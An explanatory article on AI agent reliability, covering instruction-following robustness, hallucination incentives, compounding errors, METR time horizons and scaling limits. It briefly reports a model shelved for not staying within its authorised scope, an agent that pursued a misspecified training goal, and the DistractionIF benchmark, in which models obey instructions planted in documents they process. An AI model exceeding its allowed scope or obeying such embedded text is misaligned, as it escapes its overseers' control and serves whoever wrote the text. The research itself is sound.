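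Unreliable behaviour can also keep a model from reaching users. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

### Sensitivity to wording

An agent's instructions vary as well as its tasks, because two people rarely phrase the same request identically. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFEval++ to measure how well models handle this variation. It has 541 test cases, each with ten related prompts, and a model passes a case only if it follows all ten. If the original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, one variant may reword the request,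 another may ask for around 450 words, and a third may add a rule about paragraph spacing.

GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but only about 78% when it had to pass all ten variants of each prompt, a relative drop of 18.3%. The older GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 dropped by 54.7%, so the newer model was more reliable by this measure as well as more accurate. The ranking of the models still changed somewhat, with Gemma-3-27B placing 17th on the original prompts but 7th on the stricter measure.

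The drop could occur even if new wording did not confuse GPT-5, because ten prompts give a model ten chances to fail. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures clustered in certain cases. But the cause may matter less to a user than the fact that a model with a score of 96% failed at least one variant in more than a fifth of the cases.

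Size alone is a poor predictor of how much a model's accuracy changes between versions of the same prompt, at least among small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion weights on several versions of the same prompts and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. The correlation between size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks, and none was statistically significant. In judging the sentiment of film reviews, the gap was 3 points for a model with 3.1 billion weights and 50 points for one with 7.2 billion.

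The same study shows how a test can make models look unreliable when they are not. When a prompt asked five of the models to reason before answering, their measured accuracy on science questions fell by 72–88%. The scoring program read only the first character of each response, which was now the start of the reasoning. Scoring the final answer instead recovered almost all of the loss. The largest gap on the film reviews, 92 points, came from a model trained to reason at length, so the scoring method may have contributed to that figure too.

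### Tests on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is when larger models do worse on a task. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, found an example in how models handle pasted text. A user might ask for a translation of a document that contains a leftover note such as "revise this paragraph" or "output as JSON". The model should translate the note instead of obeying it. Each document in their benchmark, DistractionIF, contains three such distractions, and a model passes only if it does the task, obeys none of them and keeps the right format.

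Among Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first, the pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Reasoning first made most of the smaller models worse. It helped three models, including the largest, that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word. Because size and design varied together, the experiment could not show whether size or design made reasoning useful.

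Su and colleagues attribute the decline to a stronger tendency in large models to find instructions in a text. To test this, they measured how surprising different responses were to each model, comparing correct responses with ones that had followed the distractions. By their measure, the distracted responses were 2.24 times as surprising as the correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times as surprising for one with 32 billion weights. This narrowing supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the distracted responses all came from the largest Qwen3 model. They may be less surprising to a mid-sized model partly because it writes in a similar way to the largest one.

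More capability made this weakness worse in the Qwen3 family, but the leading commercial models generally did better than the Qwen3 models, although none was fully robust. Targeted training also reduced the weakness. Su and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on 2,000 examples of the problem. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the instruction and document were in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model. Its ability to follow ordinary instructions did not decline.

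The evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, is less clear. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, rotated, scaled and cropped images, or wrote text on them. For 37.6% of images, at least one of these changes altered a small Qwen3-VL model's answer. Text that named an answer had the most effect, changing the model's answer for 19.2% of the altered images, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box. Shifting the images made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so comparing accuracy before and after would have hidden most of the instability.

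Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models were more accurate but no more robust. Part of their evidence is that when an image changed, the larger models' internal representations shifted at least as much as those of smaller models. Such a shift may not change the model's answer, so it is weaker evidence about failures that a user would notice.

Chakrabarti (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint from July that nobody appears to have replicated. The paper covers hallucinations, or false claims that a model presents as fact, in long answers. Chakrabarti compared the rate of unsupported claims at the start and end of answers by eleven models, and argues that bigger models are less reliable because this rate grows faster within their answers. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models on one benchmark, with the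 rates at the end calculated from the other figures.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims at the start | 63.0% | 11.1% |
| Relative increase by the end | 13.9% | 152.8% |
| Unsupported claims at the end | about 72% | about 28% |
| Supported claims over the whole answer | 37.1% | 75.2% |

The larger model gets worse more quickly, but even at the end of an answer it makes far fewer unsupported claims than the smaller one. The contrast is partly arithmetic, since a rate of 63% cannot more than double. Across the three benchmarks, the share of supported claims mostly rose with model size, although the Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights scored below the one with 14 billion on two of them. If reliability means how rarely a model is wrong, these figures do not support the claim in the title.

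Chakrabarti's more useful finding is that errors in larger models tend to come in runs. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to follow another unsupported claim as to follow a supported one. In a model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. A common way to detect hallucinations is to generate an answer several times and check how much it varies. The signal from this method was about 30% weaker for the later errors in a run than for the first. If other researchers confirm these findings, a reader who finds one false statement in a long answer should be more suspicious of the sentences after it.

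### Rewards for guessing

Language models may hallucinate, and make the confident errors that Zhou and colleagues observed, because developers reward them for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer will score higher on average if it guesses.

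Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will get about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it declines to guess, it will get 60 right and none wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the guesser higher, even though most users would probably prefer the cautious model. If the scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about 40 and the cautious model 60. With a penalty of λ points for an error, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 3 points sets that threshold at 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend that the designers of widely used benchmarks change their scoring, instead of adding a few separate tests for hallucination.

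Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, applied the same idea to training. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for a safe fallback, such as declining to answer, undoing changes or handing the task to another model. A model that maximises its average reward should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above c.

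In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to produce this behaviour. In one maze, the agent could either look for the goal or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. It chose the safe square every time when the reward for the safe square was 0.4, and almost stopped using it when the reward was 0.1. This happens because the training signal shrinks as one outcome becomes nearly certain. Once an agent always falls back, it no longer sees the successes that would teach it to look for the goal.

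Arora and colleagues changed the quantity that training maximises to

(1 − c)·log P(success) + c·log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of P(success) falls without limit as P(success) approaches zero, so training always gives the model some incentive to attempt the task. If the model solves a problem with probability q when it tries, the best policy under this formula is to attempt it every time when q is at least c, and otherwise a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8, a model with a 20% chance of success would try a quarter of the time, whereas under the simple average reward it would never try.

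Researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems and told it in each prompt how cautious to be. On questions from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious. The share of all questions it answered correctly was only 3.1 percentage points lower at the cautious setting. It must therefore have declined at least 73% of the questions at that setting, and at most about two thirds of the answers it gave were right. That is much better than at the boldest setting, where at most about a fifth of attempts succeeded, but users would still have to check the answers.

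Caution did not always reduce successes. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the share of games the model won from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut its errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suspect that a model that learns to avoid mines reaches safer positions, from which the game is easier to finish. The model trained on mathematics also became better at recognising unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine. At its most cautious setting, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a standard model of the same size, on a measure that combines how many of these questions a model declines and how often it is right to decline.

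These results suggest that developers can train a model to recognise some of its own limits without labelling in advance which problems are too hard. However, the language models in the experiments had at most 4 billion weights, and Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks. Someone also has to decide what counts as a safe fallback for each kind of work. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a database update may leave the records worse than if it had never started.

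## How small error rates add up over long tasks

An agent that updates a database or reconciles a month of expenses has to get many steps right, so even a small chance of error at each step can make the whole task likely to fail. For the same reason, a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible.

### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p³, and all n with probability

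P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 99.9% raises its completion rate to 90%.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. Changing these assumptions can greatly change the result. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, so its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Errors that cluster in a few tasks also ruin fewer tasks than errors spread evenly. An agent that gets 10% of steps wrong in one task out of ten, and none wrong in the others, averages 99% accuracy per step but completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks.

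Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Between the last two rows, accuracy per step rises by only 0.09 percentage points. A test of single steps would barely detect that improvement, so Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Their argument depends on the error rate continuing to fall by large factors, and the formula does not show what resources each further cut would require.

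### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though their accuracy on the first turn was about the same.

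Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They judged each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake carried forward did not count as a new one. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

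This effect matters most when the agent can still recover from an early error, because further errors make recovery less likely. If one error already ruins the task, further errors don't change the success rate.

The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do many more additions within a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These figures predate several newer generations of models. Sinha and colleagues regard success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and often more than one correct plan.

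### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, therefore measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. The current data cover 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's figure instead, for example because too few people succeeded. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to them that can be written as

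P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%. A horizon of four hours refers to work that takes a person four hours. The model itself may finish much sooner, and METR's calculation ignores how long it takes.

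### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, which is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

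Under the model, the horizon for a success rate q is also ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, T₅₀. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times T₅₀, and the 99% horizon is only 0.0145 times T₅₀. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do tasks of about five hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability.

Ord found that his curve fitted the models of early 2025 about as well as METR's curve did, with one fewer adjustable parameter. The table compares his predictions with METR's estimates for those and later models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdko. The first four rows use METR's older task suite.

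| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min |

All five 80% horizons are shorter than predicted. Claude Opus 4.5 has the largest gap, but that gap is weak evidence by itself. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the lower figure would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the estimate. METR also calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, so a few odd failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. Still, if the gaps were only noise, we would expect some models to have longer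 horizons than predicted.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, Ord accepted another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve describes the data better. This curve has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale. With k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which would put the 80% horizon at 0.15 of the 50% horizon. People's estimate was 0.37, so with the same 50% horizon they would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord warned that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, yet the first gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. The data do not show which is right.

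Compounding errors may not be why success falls with task length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. In the simplest version, the odds of success are h to t, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. This ratio matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost exactly, and deriving it requires no assumption about steps.

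### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a short 80% horizon, even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Averaging the two success curves gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, close to the figures for GPT-5. A single half-life of 2 hours 20 minutes would give an 80% horizon of 45 minutes.

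The average falls quickly at first because the agent soon starts to fail the hard tasks. Once it fails nearly all of them, the remaining successes come from easy tasks, and the curve flattens. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, although this is not true on any task. The average would also mislead a user about particular tasks, since at 22 minutes this agent completes 99% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones.

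METR's data show large differences between tasks of similar length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of its sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. They also found that average difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes humans increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both fall in that range, so a small change in success rate could shift them a lot.

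In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot show that failure rates fall during a task. If β is at most 1, the same curve could come from tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes over a task. If the rate is constant, two runs at length t should both succeed as often as one run at length 2t, because squaring the chance of success has the same effect as doubling the task's length. The 50% horizon for two successes should then be half the ordinary one. It should be half or less if the average failure rate falls as a task goes on, and half or more if the average rate rises.

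Zhao's median estimates for the leading models imply a figure of about 70% on METR's newer suite and 76% on the older one, which suggests that failure rates rise as a task goes on. But when Zhao used only the newer-suite tasks with times from actual human attempts, the result was not statistically clear for any of the ten leading models. The analysis also assumes that runs are independent and that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder throughout, agents could produce the same figures without getting worse as they work. Settling the question would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

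### How fast the horizons are growing

The 80% horizon has been growing about as fast as the 50% horizon. In Ord's summary of METR's first results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Growth has since sped up. METR (2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 131 days for models released since 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon and both double every four months, later models will do today's 50% tasks with 80% reliability in about nine months. These trends are strong evidence against treating 80% reliability as a fixed barrier, though an agent at that level still fails one task in five.

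The size of the latest gains is much less certain. Changing the task suite alone raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its limit was. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's caution about noise in the result for Claude Mythos Preview. The noise may also explain some of the recent divergence between the 50% and 80% horizons, as the online discussion *METR Time Horizons* suggests. There is some reason to trust Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours more than the 16-hour figure, because it is further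 inside the range the suite covers.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

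A model that completes longer tasks on a benchmark may not be able to complete equally long tasks at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and success is harder to define. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of office work, but it does not show that METR's trend is wrong for the tasks METR uses.

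### Whether errors become less coherent

How often an agent fails on long tasks is a separate question from whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the second question by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Suppose two agents should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. One always chooses 23, so all its error is bias. The other chooses 17 half the time and 23 half the time, so its average is right and all its error is variance. Both have an average squared error of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

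The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer and could explain this pattern, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones. Length still may not be the cause, because a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure.

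As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of increasing size to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to that point, but their errors were more incoherent because bias fell faster than variance. A more incoherent model therefore doesn't necessarily fail more often.

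Variance is also the easier part to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.10 and variance is 0.20, averaging ten answers cuts total error from 0.30 to 0.12. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file usually can't go back and average ten attempts.

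These results are compatible with the high agreement between repeated runs in METR's data, which record only success or failure. Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a coding task's tests each attempt passed. An agent that fails every attempt by breaking something different each time is therefore incoherent by their measure, even though METR's data would show it as perfectly consistent.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks where they believe the training objective matched what developers wanted. When the objective does not match, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level failed this way, because its training had rewarded the wrong goal as fully as the right one.

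## Whether scaling trends extend to very low failure rates

An agent that cannot repair its errors needs 99.99% accuracy per step to complete 99% of its 100-step tasks. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks cannot measure a failure rate that low. People who expect larger models to reach it therefore have to extrapolate from the much higher failure rates that researchers have measured.

### What a scaling law predicts

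The best-known scaling law for language models, the Chinchilla law, has the same form as the one for heart recordings:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The loss L, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, is the average of −ln(p) over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, cites corrected estimates of about 0.348 for the exponent α and 0.366 for the exponent β. At those values, cutting both of the terms that shrink as N and D grow tenfold would take about 750 times as many weights and 540 times as much text. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so it would increase about 400,000 times.

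The scaling law describes average loss on text from a fixed source, and rare kinds of text hardly affect that average. If one passage in 10,000 is of a rare kind and the loss on those passages falls from 5 to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.00045. The average would also rise very little if the model became much worse at them.

Loss is also different from failure. A model that gives the right word a probability of 51% has a loss of 0.67 on that word, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01, but both would choose the right word. A developer who wants to predict failures therefore needs a trend fitted to failures rather than to loss.

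### The price of a nine

If the error rate falls as a power of compute, C^(−α), then dividing the error rate by ten takes 10^(1/α) times as much compute.

| Exponent α | Compute to halve errors | Compute for one more nine | Compute for two more nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | about 2,150 times | about 4.6 million times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 10²⁰ times |

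Under a power law, each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies the cost by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.3 and constant prices, a system that reached 90% accuracy for $1 million would cost about $2.2 billion to bring to 99% and $4.6 trillion to bring to 99.9%.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, put the exponents of language models at 0.05 to 0.10 and conclude that further scaling is unsustainable. They cite Sharma and Kaplan's geometric explanation for such small exponents. A model that learns a smooth function of d independent quantities has to divide a d-dimensional space into small cells and approximate the function in each. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2^d but reduces the squared error of a straight-line approximation only 16-fold, so loss falls as N^(−4/d). Succi and colleagues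 estimate d at around 100 for current chatbots, which would give an exponent of 0.04, or less for rougher functions.

Exponents are comparable only if they refer to the same resource, as *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out. The Chinchilla exponents of about 0.35 for weights and for text amount to about 0.18 for compute, because a developer has to increase both. Exponents also vary between models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. On one task, the fitted exponent ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across five families of language model. If errors followed a pure power law with these exponents, cutting the error rate tenfold would take about 37 times the resources in the family with the highest exponent and over a billion times in the family with the lowest.

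### The effect of a floor

The floor E applies to loss. If the failure rate also has a floor, some nines of reliability can't be reached by adding compute. Suppose the failure rate is 1% + 9%·C^(−0.3), where C is compute as a multiple of today's. Reducing it from 10% to 2% then takes about 1,500 times today's compute, compared with about 210 times without the floor. Reaching 1.1% takes over three million times today's compute, and no amount of compute gets below 1%.

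But a floor on loss does not imply a floor on failures. No model can predict with certainty which word follows "she ordered a cup of", but "tea" and "coffee" are both acceptable. Some researchers have used this distinction to argue that the small published exponents are misleading, because the fits ignored the floor on loss.

Succi and colleagues reply that progress is slow regardless of the cause. In their formula, if the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 1/3 and the floor is a tenth of the starting loss, the total loss appears to have an exponent of 0.30 at first. The apparent exponent drops to 0.16 after a thousandfold increase in scale and to 0.03 after a millionfold increase. They are right about total loss, but the part above the floor matters more for reliability, since the rest reflects choices between acceptable words. With an exponent of 1/3, that part falls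 tenfold for each thousandfold increase in scale, which is a large increase but far smaller than the ten-billionfold increase in the table.

Small experiments give poor estimates of where a floor lies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted the same scaling law to independent samples, each with 128 training runs at each of four model sizes between 4 million and 34 million weights. The fits agreed well near the data, and small-scale laws successfully predicted results about ten times further out. Beyond that, the fits diverged, and their estimates of the floor varied wildly.

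A small floor in the error rate can be hard to detect until compute has grown enormously. If one curve falls as 10%·C^(−0.3), where C is compute, and another falls in the same way towards a floor of 0.1%, their error rates after a hundredfold increase in compute are 2.5% and 2.6%, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect. After a billionfold increase, they are 0.02% and 0.12%. A floor is hard to rule out even when a fit finds none. For six tasks with Qwen2.5 models, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports no fitted floor above 0.002, but even a floor of 0.002 would rule out the third nine (99.9%). In one fit for detecting malicious instructions hidden in a text, the 90% interval for the floor ran from 0 to 0.033.

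### Situations that have not come up yet

A power law can arise simply because some situations are rare. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked this out for a system that memorises every situation it meets and fails on every new one. Suppose the situations follow a Zipf law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the k-th most common one has a probability θₖ proportional to k^(−s), with s above 1. After n examples, the probability that the next situation is new is

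Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)ⁿ ≈ c·n^(−(s−1)/s)

where c is a constant. In each term of the sum, θₖ is the chance that situation k comes up next, and (1 − θₖ)ⁿ is the chance that it did not come up in the first n examples.

The exponent follows from two steps. After n examples, the system has probably met the situations with probabilities above about 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/s) most common ones. The situations rarer than the K most common have a combined probability of about K^(−(s−1)). Substituting n^(1/s) for K gives n^(−(s−1)/s).

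For s = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so a tenfold cut in failures takes 1,000 times as much data. The chance of an unseen situation is about 9% after 1,000 examples, 0.9% after a million and 0.09% after a billion. A tenfold cut takes 100 times as much data for s = 2, and 100 billion times as much for s = 1.1, where rare situations make up far more of the total.

If there are only m equally likely situations, the chance that the next one is new falls much faster, as e^(−n/m). Each additional nine of reliability then requires the same number of additional examples, about 2.3 times m. With 1,000 situations, that is about 2,300 more examples per nine. Whether each nine requires the same number of additional examples or a multiple of the previous number therefore depends on how the rare cases are distributed, and a test of average accuracy gives little information about that.

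### What generalisation changes

A system that generalises does not have to be trained on every situation. For example, 1,000 kinds of object, 100 positions and 50 kinds of lighting make five million combinations, but a model that learns each element separately has only 1,150 things to learn.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied how this affects the power law. They generated artificial data with a grammar, in which a class label expands into a few symbols, each of these expands into further symbols, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m possible expansions, or rules, and the rules on one level follow a Zipf law. A network has to recover the label from the final sequence. Once the number of examples P is well above P₀, the error is approximately

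b^(L−1)·(P/P₀)^(−(s−1)/s), with P₀ = v·m^(L−1)

where v is the number of different symbols on each level and b is the number of symbols in one expansion. Experiments with image-recognition networks closely matched the predicted curves.

In one of their settings, with two levels, pairs of symbols, and v = m = 25, the grammar can produce 390,625 different sequences, but P₀ is only 625. Generalisation therefore makes the error start falling far earlier than memorisation would, but the exponent is the same as Hutter's. The network must be able to interpret every part of a sequence to label it correctly, so one unfamiliar rule is enough to cause an error. Rare rules therefore play the role that rare situations play in Hutter's model.

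For next-symbol prediction, by contrast, the long-run exponent depended on the layered structure of the grammar, and the Zipf law affected only the details of the curve. A language model's average loss could therefore follow a smooth trend that is a poor guide to how often rare rules cause outright failures. Artificial grammars are much simpler than language or driving, so this result justifies caution about extrapolating from loss but does not measure how real systems behave.

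How hard it is to cut a real system's failure rate by another factor of ten depends on whether the remaining failures involve new combinations of things it has learned or rules it has not learned. A self-driving car trained to recognize stop signs and printed shirts may correctly handle a stop sign printed on a shirt, even if it has never seen that combination. But if it has never learned that a traffic officer's gestures override a sign, more photographs of ordinary signs will not help.

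### Whether fitted trends hold

All these calculations assume that a curve keeps its shape. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. They found that on 18 of them (39%), accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising suddenly.

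The choice of text for measuring loss could even change which training data looked better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another web collection, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Small differences between experiments also mattered. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose and fell in Gadre's experiment but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details.

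These results are compatible with larger models improving on most tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was missing from one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, and it appeared in the study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better measurement methods could make predictions more reliable. They advise establishing that a trend exists for a given task before relying on it. A developer who wants to extrapolate to four nines needs much more evidence, because the trend must also continue far below the failure rates in the data.

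Under Hutter's formula, a learning curve can flatten without warning. Suppose 100 common situations make up 90% of cases and 100,000 rare ones make up the rest, with equal probabilities inside each group. A system that memorises situations cuts its error to about 11% within 500 examples. Extrapolating the steep early fall would predict 1% at that point, but the system needs about 2.3 million examples to reach 1%, because it has to learn the rare situations.

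Curves can also bend upwards. If a task needs ten correct steps, increasing the accuracy of each step from 70% to 90% raises the completion rate from 3% to 35%. Scoring each step separately would have shown the earlier progress. Lourie and colleagues note that finer scoring removes some of these sudden jumps but not others.

### A theoretical ceiling on reliability

Majumdar argues that some tasks have a ceiling that no model can exceed. He defines it as

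R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

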